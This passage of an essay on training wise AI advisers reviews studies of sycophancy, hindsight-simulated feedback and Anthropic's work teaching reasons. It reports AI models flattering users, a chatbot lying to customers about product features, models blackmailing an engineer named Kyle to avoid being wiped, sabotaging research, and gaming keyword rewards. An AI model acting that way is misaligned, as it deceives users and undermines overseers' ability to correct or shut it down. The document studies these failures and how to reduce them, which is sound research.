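| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply, on a 7-point scale | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

Participants rated the endorsing replies higher, trusted them more and were more willing to come back for advice. They often described the endorsing model as "objective" or "fair". In letters to the other person, 50% of those who had been endorsed apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest. Neither a machine-like tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI affected participants' judgement of who was right.

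The endorsing replies also mentioned the other person less. Willa might get a warm letter about her patience, with little about how her daughter sees the quarrel.

We can be fairly sure that the endorsing advice was worse in the imagined disputes, because a large group of people had already judged the writer to be at fault. We can be less sure about the real conflicts, where nobody had established who was right and the disapproving model may sometimes have been unfair. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so part of each effect could come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. And they measured what people intended to do, not whether they reconciled. Even so, people in the first two experiments rated the wrong advice higher, and a developer who trained a model on those ratings would get more of it.

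### Inaction, ignored priorities and social pressure

Researchers link chat training to omission bias as well as sycophancy. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by doing something more severely than equal harm caused by doing nothing. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who found a strong omission bias in language models and evidence that fine-tuning them as chatbots can induce it. If speaking up and keeping quiet were equally likely to cost Willa a child's trust, a model with this bias would advise her to keep quiet.

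Singh and colleagues tested whether models can set such habits aside when told what matters most. They gave ten small and medium-sized models 90 dilemmas, first without guidance and then with a ranked list of priorities, such as protecting humans before animals and animals before robots. Depending on the model, 14.0% to 27.4% of choices violated the ranking both before and after the model received it.

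Some of these failures are defensible. All ten models would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one. Nine of them mostly refused to push a person in front of it, even when told to minimise the number of people harmed, and many people would refuse too. But one model, told to put humans before robots, chose to push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four robots, on the grounds that the robots could rescue people later.

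Singh and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training, which teaches models to avoid anything that resembles harm. They didn't compare models before and after such training, so their explanation is a plausible guess. If it's right, rewarding models for what looks good may have taught them both to agree too readily with Willa about her daughter and to ignore her when she says keeping the family together matters most.

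A good adviser should also know when to change its mind. If Willa writes back that her son has just bought a car, the advice should probably change. If she writes only that everyone in the family disagrees, that is weaker evidence, because she hasn't given their reasons. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models with notes like the second, which said that experts or most people favoured a particular option.

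| Strong notes, average of nine models | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first, without a note | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Right answers abandoned after a misleading note | 31.8% | 37.1% |
| Wrong answers corrected after a helpful note | 40.2% | 36.8% |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that on moral questions models follow pressure whether or not it is right. This is hard to accept as it stands, because the top row shows that the models' moral answers matched the key no more often than random guesses between the two options would. A model with no information about the key can't tell a helpful note from a misleading one, since both contradict its answer, so the two rates would be equal whatever the model's character. GPT-4o's score of only 48.6% is odd, because the questions came from ETHICS, the set of clear-cut scenarios that Delphi's developers also used. Something may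 have gone wrong when the researchers turned the scenarios into two-way choices.

The experiment does show that a note containing no reasons often changes a model's moral answer. Asking GPT-4o to reason briefly first raised the share of right answers it abandoned from 13.1% to 34.1%. Telling models to judge independently more than halved the average rate at which they abandoned right answers, but it also more than halved their corrections of wrong ones. A developer who trained a model only to stand firm might get one that also ignores the car.

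### Whether the fault was only in the weighting

One could reply that human feedback is fine and OpenAI just gave one signal too much weight. OpenAI's second account partly supports this. Its earlier models had also learned from ratings, and restoring one of them brought back more balanced behaviour.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, provides the best evidence for the reply. Agreement isn't a fault when the user is right, so the researchers labelled whether each user's claim was valid before checking whether raters had preferred the more agreeable answer. The table gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

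| Claim by the user | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Chatbot Arena (users) | Community Alignment (raters in five countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues analysed, raters favoured agreement much more when the user had the facts right than when the user was wrong about a moral matter. Some of their apparent preference for flattery was therefore probably a preference for correct answers. The raters for Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, even leaned slightly against agreeing with invalid moral claims, so human feedback doesn't have to reward flattery.

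But Chatbot Arena's votes come from ordinary users judging replies to their own questions, so of the three they are the closest to the clicks of ChatGPT users. Those voters favoured agreement most strongly where it was least deserved. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* about the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, calls sycophancy a predictable by-product of rewards based on user preference. That seems right for feedback of this kind.

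Replacing users with an AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small model on rubrics for 20 values and on rubrics for their opposites. Unwarranted agreement averaged 39.9% with the values and 36.9% with their opposites. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it, but each of the 20 values led to more unwarranted agreement than its opposite.

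So the reply is right that a developer can reduce sycophancy by choosing raters carefully and giving users' clicks less weight. But to set that weight, the developer has to know when agreement is a mistake. This is easy to judge when Willa gets the law on unwritten loans wrong, but much harder when she writes that her daughter "can't let go of" the money, because deciding whether to accept that description is a large part of a wise adviser's task. OpenAI used tests to help choose its weights, and the results all looked good even though the update was sycophantic.

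### Sycophancy in later models

Developers report large improvements since 2025. On a test listed in Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, GPT-4o scored 14.5 for sycophancy, and two versions of GPT-5 scored 5.2 and 4, which are 64% and 72% lower. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an assessment of companies' claims, says Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 on Anthropic's own test.

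Other evidence is less encouraging. In a November 2026 news report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, Губайловский describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of the weaknesses disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three got worse, including the tendency to agree with the user. An informal trial in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* had mixed results. ChatGPT pushed back on the claim that social media makes people happier, but when the writer claimed the opposite, its reply began "Broadly, yes."

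These findings can all be true, because both the models and the tests differ greatly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, some as recent as GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, the same 3,298 messages, each written to invite agreement. Depending on the model, between 0.18% and 47.88% of replies agreed when they should not have. A developer can evidently train a model that almost never fails this test, at least where annotators can decide in advance what deserves agreement.

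Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message also raised unwarranted agreement in all 14 models, by 0.3 percentage points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, the average rate was 14.0% when users sounded open to disagreement and 34.2% when they didn't. Willa would therefore be most likely to get a flattering answer if she had already made up her mind.

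## Rating advice after its consequences are known

People who click thumbs-up on a chatbot's advice usually haven't followed it yet. They are judging it by a guess about how things will turn out, and the chatbot has just influenced that guess. If this is the main fault in their ratings, developers could fix it by asking for ratings after the consequences are known.

Waiting for real consequences is slow, though, and it means letting people act on bad advice. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model simulate what would happen after someone followed the advice, and only then collected the rating. They call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

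### A shop with hidden features

Liang and colleagues trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer needs a product with one particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and may also want to pay as little as possible. The chatbot can see a table of prices and features for three products, with some features left unspecified. The customer can't see the features and has to ask.

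The researchers collected each piece of training data in four steps:

1. A simulated customer, played by a larger language model, talks to the chatbots of two shops.
2. In each shop the customer buys one of the options or nothing.
3. The larger model simulates the outcome, for instance whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. The customer says which shop gave better service.

Ordinary RLHF leaves out the third step. Otherwise the two methods are the same, and each task used 10,000 comparisons for training.

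Because the researchers invented the products, they could calculate how much each customer really benefited:

$$U=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing}\\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature}\\ c_{\min}/c_{\text{paid}} & \text{if the product has it}\end{cases}$$

Here $c_{\text{paid}}$ is the price paid and $c_{\min}$ is the price of the cheapest product with the feature. If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost 1,438 and 1,860 dollars, buying the first scores 1 and buying the second scores 0.77.

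The table gives results for one of the chatbots, Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| When customers gave feedback | Average rating | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulation by the larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After a simulation by the chatbot's own base model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The delighted customers in the first row would have done better to buy nothing, which scores 0. The restaurant and course advisers showed the same pattern.

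### Why ratings rise while benefit falls

Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K resolution. If the chatbot tells the customer so, she leaves disappointed, with a benefit of 0. If it assures her that option A has 8K, she leaves happy, with a benefit of −1. She would rate the lie higher if asked as she left, and training on such ratings makes such lies more common. In the experiments, satisfaction rose during ordinary RLHF while benefit fell.

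More generally, let $p$ be the real probability that a product will suit the customer, and $q$ the probability she believes after the conversation. Her immediate rating depends on $q$, which the chatbot can raise just by talking. Her later rating depends much more on whether the product suits her, and talking can't change $p$. The simulator can predict the outcome without using the conversation, so a false claim doesn't improve the prediction. The chatbot therefore does best by getting her to buy a product that suits her.

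Liang and colleagues then tested two finished chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| | Ordinary RLHF | Hindsight simulation |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would think the chatbots were equally good. Participants had little at stake, because the purchases were imaginary and the chatbots' replies were pre-written, but the reversal is large.

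Something similar seems to happen with real advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs or make value-laden decisions for them. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but rates were higher when people discussed relationships. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, they gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Willa could easily come to regret sending her son a message drafted this way.

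### When people learn from experience

Hindsight helps only if the outcome reveals something about the judgement. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York physician in the early 20th century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He felt patients' tongues, predicted the disease and was always right, because he was spreading it with his hands. Each correct prediction reinforced his mistaken belief that he could detect typhoid early.

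Hogarth calls an environment *wicked* when feedback is poor, misleading or missing, and *kind* when feedback is accurate and plentiful and connects outcomes to the actions that caused them. Missing feedback is harder to notice than wrong feedback. A manager who hires only people with high test scores never finds out how the applicants they rejected would have done.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, while Gary Klein, also a psychologist, had studied firefighters whose intuitions were excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agree that people can develop skilled intuition only if their environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and they can learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback.

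The rules of chess never change, and players get quick feedback because a blunder often loses a piece within a few moves. By one estimate, masters learn to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, and strong players need about a decade to do so.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit have fairly good conditions for learning judgement, because test results eventually show who was right. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but who couldn't at first explain how they knew. Researchers identified the cues by asking the nurses about specific incidents, then turned them into a course for new nurses. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

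Kahneman and Klein write that psychotherapists get ample feedback on some short-term judgements, but that their feedback on long-term ones is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". By the same reasoning, a marriage counsellor can learn to calm a quarrel, because she sees at once whether the couple stop shouting. It's much harder for her to learn which couples should stay together, because a couple who stop coming may have made up or split up, and she may never hear which.

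Kahneman and Klein think that in most professions, people are skilled at some of their tasks but not others, which they call fractionated expertise. They also say professionals can't easily tell where their skill ends, because confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. A developer who collects demonstrations from counsellors should therefore probably trust their advice on how to word a message to Willa's son more than their predictions about whether the family will be happier in ten years if the daughter forgives the debt.

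Simulation can make a wicked environment kinder. Hogarth and Soyer let people watch a simulated random process play out many times, and their probability judgements became quite accurate on problems people usually get wrong. But those simulations had the right probabilities built in.

In Klein's "premortem", a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. Raters could do this with advice, without needing an accurate simulator. A rater who is told that Willa's children no longer speak to each other might notice that the adviser never asked why the son stopped paying. This would reveal gaps in the advice, but not how likely the disaster was.

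### Training on events that really happened

Forecasting is the nearest thing to practical judgement that comes with an objective score. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model, on 5,120 questions about politics, economics and business. The model saw only news from before a cutoff date and gave a probability $p$ that some event would happen in the following days or weeks. A second model with access to later news established what had happened. The events were already over when training began, so nobody had to wait for them. The reward was

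$$R = y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose an event really has a 70% chance of happening. A forecast of 70% earns −0.61 on average, one of 50% earns −0.69 and one of 95% earns −0.93. The model therefore does best by reporting the true chance, and a confident tone earns it nothing.

The researchers tested the model on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Training lowered its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, from 0.247 to 0.179. Answering 50% to every question would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the untrained model. Training also halved the model's calibration error, the gap between the probabilities it gave and how often such events happened. The trained model also beat an untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters.

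In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also let a model gather its own evidence while it trained on more than 2,100 questions from a betting market. It learned to cut its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, while its calibration improved by 30–40%. It matched Claude Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the cost. Gathering evidence this way is closer to metacognition than just producing a number, because the reward also affects how the model decides what it needs to find out.

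The best AI forecasters now rival the best human ones. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from people with outstanding records. The institute had last collected those people's forecasts in 2024, however, so it had to extrapolate from them. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

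Forecasting covers the part of wisdom that deals with uncertainty and consequences, and it tests that part better than raters do. The Berlin raters might give credit for "I can't be sure how this would turn out", but a forecaster who always says this scores the same as one who always answers 50%.

But forecasters answer questions that somebody else writes. A forecaster could estimate the chance that Willa's son will pay something by Easter without noticing that she should ask why he stopped, and the estimate wouldn't tell her how much the money matters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a writer who works with an AI forecasting company, argues that hard-to-quantify judgement matters less in forecasting than he used to believe, because a fast enough machine can replace it with research and base rates. It suggests that the real challenge may be working out how to use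 the forecasts. If that's right, the success of AI forecasters is only modest evidence that training on outcomes would produce a wise adviser.

Willa also needs a conditional forecast, one that compares what will happen if she writes to her son with what will happen if she doesn't. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Scott Alexander reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

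Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead her. If mothers tend to step in when a quarrel is already serious, families where the mother writes will do worse even if writing helps. Alexander describes researchers who study this problem with a strategy game because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on.

### Slow results, luck and unseen alternatives

Nobody can reset Willa's family to an earlier state, and the results of her advice will arrive slowly. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight ratings approach ideal ones as raters see more of the future, with an error that depends on how much remains unseen. If each week counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, the weeks after week $N$ carry a share $\gamma^{N+1}$ of the total weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, 95% of the weight is still to come after four weeks, 59% after a year and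 21% after three years.

*FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that makes live predictions on about 2,000 new questions a day and updates the model as the outcomes become known. A model trained this way to advise on family quarrels would be obsolete before it received most of its rewards, because the consequences of such advice take so long to appear.

Luck can also make the worse advice look better. Suppose that 70% of families who follow answer A are on good terms a year later, compared with 50% of those who follow answer B. If a rater compares one family from each group, their outcomes will differ half the time, and in 30% of those cases the family that followed B will have done better. A developer would need roughly 90 families for each answer to detect the difference reliably.

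Training can also reinforce judgements that were only lucky. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise whatever happened. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on outcomes may also drift towards forecasts near 0% or 100%. The scoring rule alone doesn't prevent this, because a common way of rescaling rewards during training can itself make a model overconfident (*AlphaBet*, 2026).

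A randomised trial with enough people can average out luck and estimate what would have happened without the advice. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group chatted with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had sought advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no higher than the control group's.

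The advice may still have been good, because general well-being is a coarse measure and good career advice might take years to help. The trial shows that researchers can collect outcomes for personal advice, and that people's willingness to follow advice is weak evidence that it helps them. But it measured the average effect of a conversation, and training requires data on which reply was better.

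An individual rater never sees what different advice would have led to, and Liang and colleagues found a chatbot that took advantage of this. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one at 950 dollars and one at 770. The chatbot, which had been trained with hindsight, mentioned only the more expensive one, and he bought it. The formula gave him a score of 0.81, but afterwards he could learn only that the racks were adjustable. Similarly, Willa might be content with a fragile truce because she never saw the proper reconciliation that better advice would have brought.

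### Simulated families and disputed endings

A simulator can show raters the alternative, but only as accurately as it can predict what would happen. In the shop, a weak simulator was nearly as useful as a strong one, probably because it mostly had to check whether a product had a feature. In Willa's case, it would have to predict how a proud, indebted man would react to a message from his mother. If the adviser and the simulator learned from the same text, and quarrels in that text usually end in forgiveness, the adviser will recommend forgiveness and the simulator will show it working. The simulated outcome would then seem to confirm the raters' approval, even though it never happened.

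Advice about people also weakens the method's main safeguard. In the shop, the simulator could ignore the conversation because only the purchase affected the outcome. But the adviser may draft Willa's message to her son, and the simulator must read it to predict his reaction. An adviser could then learn to write messages that lead the simulator to predict a good reaction, whatever their actual effect on him. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complex, multi-stage situations will need more adaptive simulations, but they don't discuss this risk.

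Even a perfect simulator would not settle how good an outcome is. The customers in the shop had a fixed requirement before they spoke to the chatbot, so everyone could agree on whether they had got what they needed. Now suppose raters could watch two possible futures for Willa's family over ten years. In one, the daughter insists on her money, gets it and rarely sees her brother again. In the other, she lets the debt go, and they spend every Christmas together, with some resentment on her side. Reasonable raters could disagree about which future is better.

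Asking the daughter ten years later might not settle which advice was better. If she insisted on the money and has spent those years without her brother, she may say that insisting was the best thing she ever did. If she let the money go and they still spend Christmas together, she may be just as sure that she was right. In either case, the advice would have helped make her the person who now rates it highly.

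## Anthropic's "difficult advice" data: training on reasons as well as choices

When the outcome can't show which advice was better, a developer can still examine the adviser's reasons. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has built much of its recent training around reasons and has published its thinking and a set of experiments.

### Judgement before rules

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long description of the character it wants its models to have. Askell and colleagues write that developers can either give a model clear rules or cultivate values and judgement that it applies case by case, and they generally prefer the second. They define good values as genuine care together with "the practical wisdom to apply this skillfully in real situations", and they are less concerned with whether Claude can theorise about ethics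 than with whether it can act well in a particular context.

Anthropic acknowledges that rules have advantages. They make a model more predictable and harder to manipulate, and they make violations easier to spot. The constitution therefore keeps seven absolute prohibitions, such as never helping anyone build weapons that could cause mass casualties. In almost all other cases the model has to weigh considerations, and Anthropic tries to explain the few rules it sets.

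Askell and colleagues give two reasons for this approach. The first is that Claude is highly capable, and people trust experienced professionals to use their judgement instead of a checklist. The second concerns generalisation. They think training a model in even a narrow behaviour often changes its broader understanding of itself, a claim researchers can test. In their example, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this doesn't help the person, might come to treat protecting itself as more important than helping. Such a model would tell Willa to see a family mediator, and it might also give her more guarded answers about her tax return.

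Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor now on Anthropic's staff, identifies the judgement the constitution describes with Aristotle's *phronesis* in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (Rozenshtein, 2026), and says no one knows how to train it. He also asks whose ethics the constitution reflects. It gives great weight to privacy and personal autonomy, while many traditions put the family or the community first. An adviser with the constitution's priorities might treat the loan as a matter between two adults, but some families would see it as a concern for the whole family and expect Willa to settle it.

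### Dilemmas that tempt a model

Anthropic began these experiments after finding that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4 family, sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known one, a model handling a company's email reads messages showing that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he called off the wipe. *Teaching Claude why*, the short version of Anthropic's account, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4.

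The long version of *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mostly reports an average over three such dilemmas. One tempts the model to blackmail someone, one to sabotage research and one to frame somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases.

Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which consisted of ordinary chats where the model couldn't send an email or use any other tool. They think that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and drew on its original training text for how AIs in such stories behave. In the sabotage dilemma, misconduct was much more common when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses a similar worry, that models trained on text about malicious AIs may come to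 behave as that text describes.

### The same choice, with and without reasons

To show the model how to behave, the researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of dilemmas much like the ones in the tests and used a second model to pick out about 10,000 responses that resisted the temptation. They then trained Sonnet 4 on these responses by supervised fine-tuning. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right choice in a very similar situation.

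Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting the demonstrations by their scores from the reward model Anthropic used for RLHF. This worked even less well than simply checking that the model hadn't done anything terrible. They suspect that the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in this setting. The result is awkward for direct training, because the reward model is supposed to stand in for the raters' judgement.

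Changing how the responses were written did work. The researchers added instructions to the system prompt while generating them. In the best version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty, act openly, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. They deleted the instructions before training and again kept only responses that resisted the temptation. These responses discussed the ethics of the situation at greater length. Training on about 30 million tokens of this data cut misconduct to about 3%, and training on 85 million cut it to about 1%.

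The supervised loss covers only what a demonstration contains, so a reason affects training only if somebody writes it down. Delphi's labels had no reasons. When a demonstration includes reasons, the model learns to write them before its choice, and they can then influence that choice.

A small calculation shows how much this could do. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which a model seriously weighs the ethics before acting, $m_1$ its rate of misconduct when it does so and $m_0$ its rate when it doesn't. The overall rate is

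$$m=q\,m_1+(1-q)\,m_0$$

To take invented rates, a model might misbehave in $m_1=1\%$ of cases when it weighs the ethics and $m_0=25\%$ when it doesn't. It would then misbehave in 22% of all cases if it weighed the ethics one time in eight, 15% if it did so five times in twelve, and 3% if it did so eleven times in twelve. Training could therefore produce the whole improvement by making the model weigh the ethics more often, without changing how it acts once it has done so.

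Published excerpts suggest that the model has to think seriously about its choice. Before training, the model wrote in one response that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", but went ahead because the stakes were high. In another response, a model trained on the later advice data considered five options, rejected the threat as manipulative, and accepted that the company was entitled to shut it down.

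The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reasons. The temporary instructions also favoured honesty and deference to people, so the responses probably differed in tone and in what the model did besides resisting. A stricter test would keep the right choice and change only the reason. For example, the model could decline to blackmail Kyle because he might record the call. If demonstrations like that also brought misconduct down to 3%, the quality of the reasons would explain little of the drop.

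### Advice for people who have the dilemma

A model trained on near copies of a test may learn little beyond the test. This seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After Anthropic trained it on dilemmas much like the test, it almost stopped blackmailing people, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

So Kutasov and colleagues built a quite different dataset, the difficult-advice data, in which the person has the dilemma and the model, which is under no threat of being wiped, only gives advice. The person could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight, and asks what to do.

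They made the data in six steps:

1. They divided the constitution into sections.
2. A model invented situations related to each section, in which somebody needs help with a difficult problem that matters a good deal. One was a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafted the person's message.
4. Claude reviewed the message and improved it, for instance by making it sound less like a well-organised report.
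5. Claude answered, with temporary instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the conversation next to the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

The process could have started with an invented message from Willa. Her son says he could repay his sister at once if Willa signed a form falsely stating that he works for her, because the bank would then lend him the money. A first answer might just warn her that this is fraud. A rewritten one might add that her son would still be in debt, but to a bank that would be less forgiving than his sister, and suggest that the three of them work out what he can afford.

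| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, right choices | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, right choices with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice without step 4 | | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | | 19% |

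Training on three million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like data. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour on a broader automated assessment. These results are the strongest evidence in the study that explained examples generalise, since the model was trained on advice to other people and then behaved better when it had an incentive to misbehave itself.

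Without the final rewrite, the advice data hardly helped. This is surprising, because the answers from step 5 were also written under instructions to follow the constitution, and similar instructions had been enough to reach 3% on test-like data. Perhaps passable explanations are enough when the training situations resemble the test, but the model needs better ones to apply a lesson to different situations. The smaller amount of data may also have contributed. We can conclude from the 19% that the quality of the answer matters, but the rewrite could change the advice, the reasons and the tone together, so we can't tell which of these made the difference.

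### Documents and stories about good conduct

Kutasov and colleagues then tried teaching the constitution without any demonstrations of Claude at work. They generated documents that discuss it, in the form of blog posts, podcast transcripts and the like, and stories about AIs that behave well. They trained a base model on these before teaching it to chat. Its blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% for a model that skipped the documents. (Both had had very little safety training, which is why the starting figure is so high.)

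A story can describe what a character thinks while deciding, so it can teach reasons along with actions. The researchers wrote about 12,000 stories in which an AI shows good mental health, for example by setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, but adding them to the documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked too.

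Developers usually follow such training with a lot of reinforcement learning, which might undo it. In a test with four versions of a smaller model, the versions that started out better behaved remained better behaved than the others. But the reinforcement learning in this test rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the earlier training.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when some training examples contradict the principles a model has been taught. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading ships, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and plain profit-seeking led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples (2%) favoured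 profit instead, it followed the charter 13% of the time, though it still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before.

Two of the charter's rules appeared in the documents but never in the later examples. The documents raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in one large model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Descriptions of good conduct therefore influence behaviour in cases that nobody demonstrated, though not reliably.

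In a harsher test, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026, *It's Just a Small Weapon*) trained a small open model to follow a constitution and then rewarded it for breaking the rules. It ended up giving harmful answers nearly as often as a model that had never learned the constitution, though it took longer to get there. In 92% of its harmful answers, its reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the other model.

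Khursheed and colleagues compared constitutions that had the same rules, with and without reasons, and found little difference. This seems to contradict Anthropic's result, perhaps because the reasons they gave were odd. They justified the rule against harming people by the national interest, arguing that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting it. Learning this doesn't teach a model what is wrong with hurting someone. Li and colleagues, whose related work they cite, found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

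Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if later training rewarded cheating. An adviser's later training might reward it for getting thumbs-up clicks. That could teach a model to stop questioning Willa's account of her daughter, even if it had learned from excellent explanations why it should question it. The model could probably justify the change with a thoughtful paragraph about respecting a mother's perspective.

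### Rewarding the language of a moral theory

Reinforcement learning can also reward reasons directly. An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, tried this with 680 two-option dilemmas on which human annotators had disagreed. They had Claude Sonnet 4 work out what one should do under each of three moral theories. Utilitarianism is about which action produces the most good, deontology about what one's duties are, and virtue ethics about what kind of person one should be. In one dilemma, a soldier finds a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. The verdict was to kill him under utilitarianism and to refuse under the other two theories.

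An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing. They trained a small language model separately for each theory, with the reward

$$R=R_{\text{choice}}+\min(0.3\,k,\;2)$$

$R_{\text{choice}}$ is 3 if the model picks the option the theory recommends, −1 if it picks the other, and −3 if its choice is unclear. $k$ is the number of words from a list associated with the theory that appear in the model's reasoning.

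A wrong choice with seven of the right words earns 1, and a right choice with none of them earns 3, so the model can't make up for a wrong choice by using the right words. But a right choice with seven of the words earns 5, whether or not they add up to an argument. If "promise" and "duty" were on the list, a deontological adviser could earn credit by telling Willa that her son has a duty to keep his promises, even if he never promised anything.

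| Theory the model was trained on | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontology | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

The 0.964 doesn't mean that the model gave the utilitarian answer to 96% of the test dilemmas. If $s_f$ is roughly the share of dilemmas in which the model chooses as theory $f$ recommends, its score for that theory is

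$$\tilde{s}_f=\frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_g e^{s_g/\tau}}$$

where the sum runs over the three theories and $\tau$ is a positive constant. A small $\tau$ magnifies differences. At $\tau=0.1$, a model that agreed with utilitarianism on 80% of the dilemmas and with each of the other theories on 40% would score 0.965.

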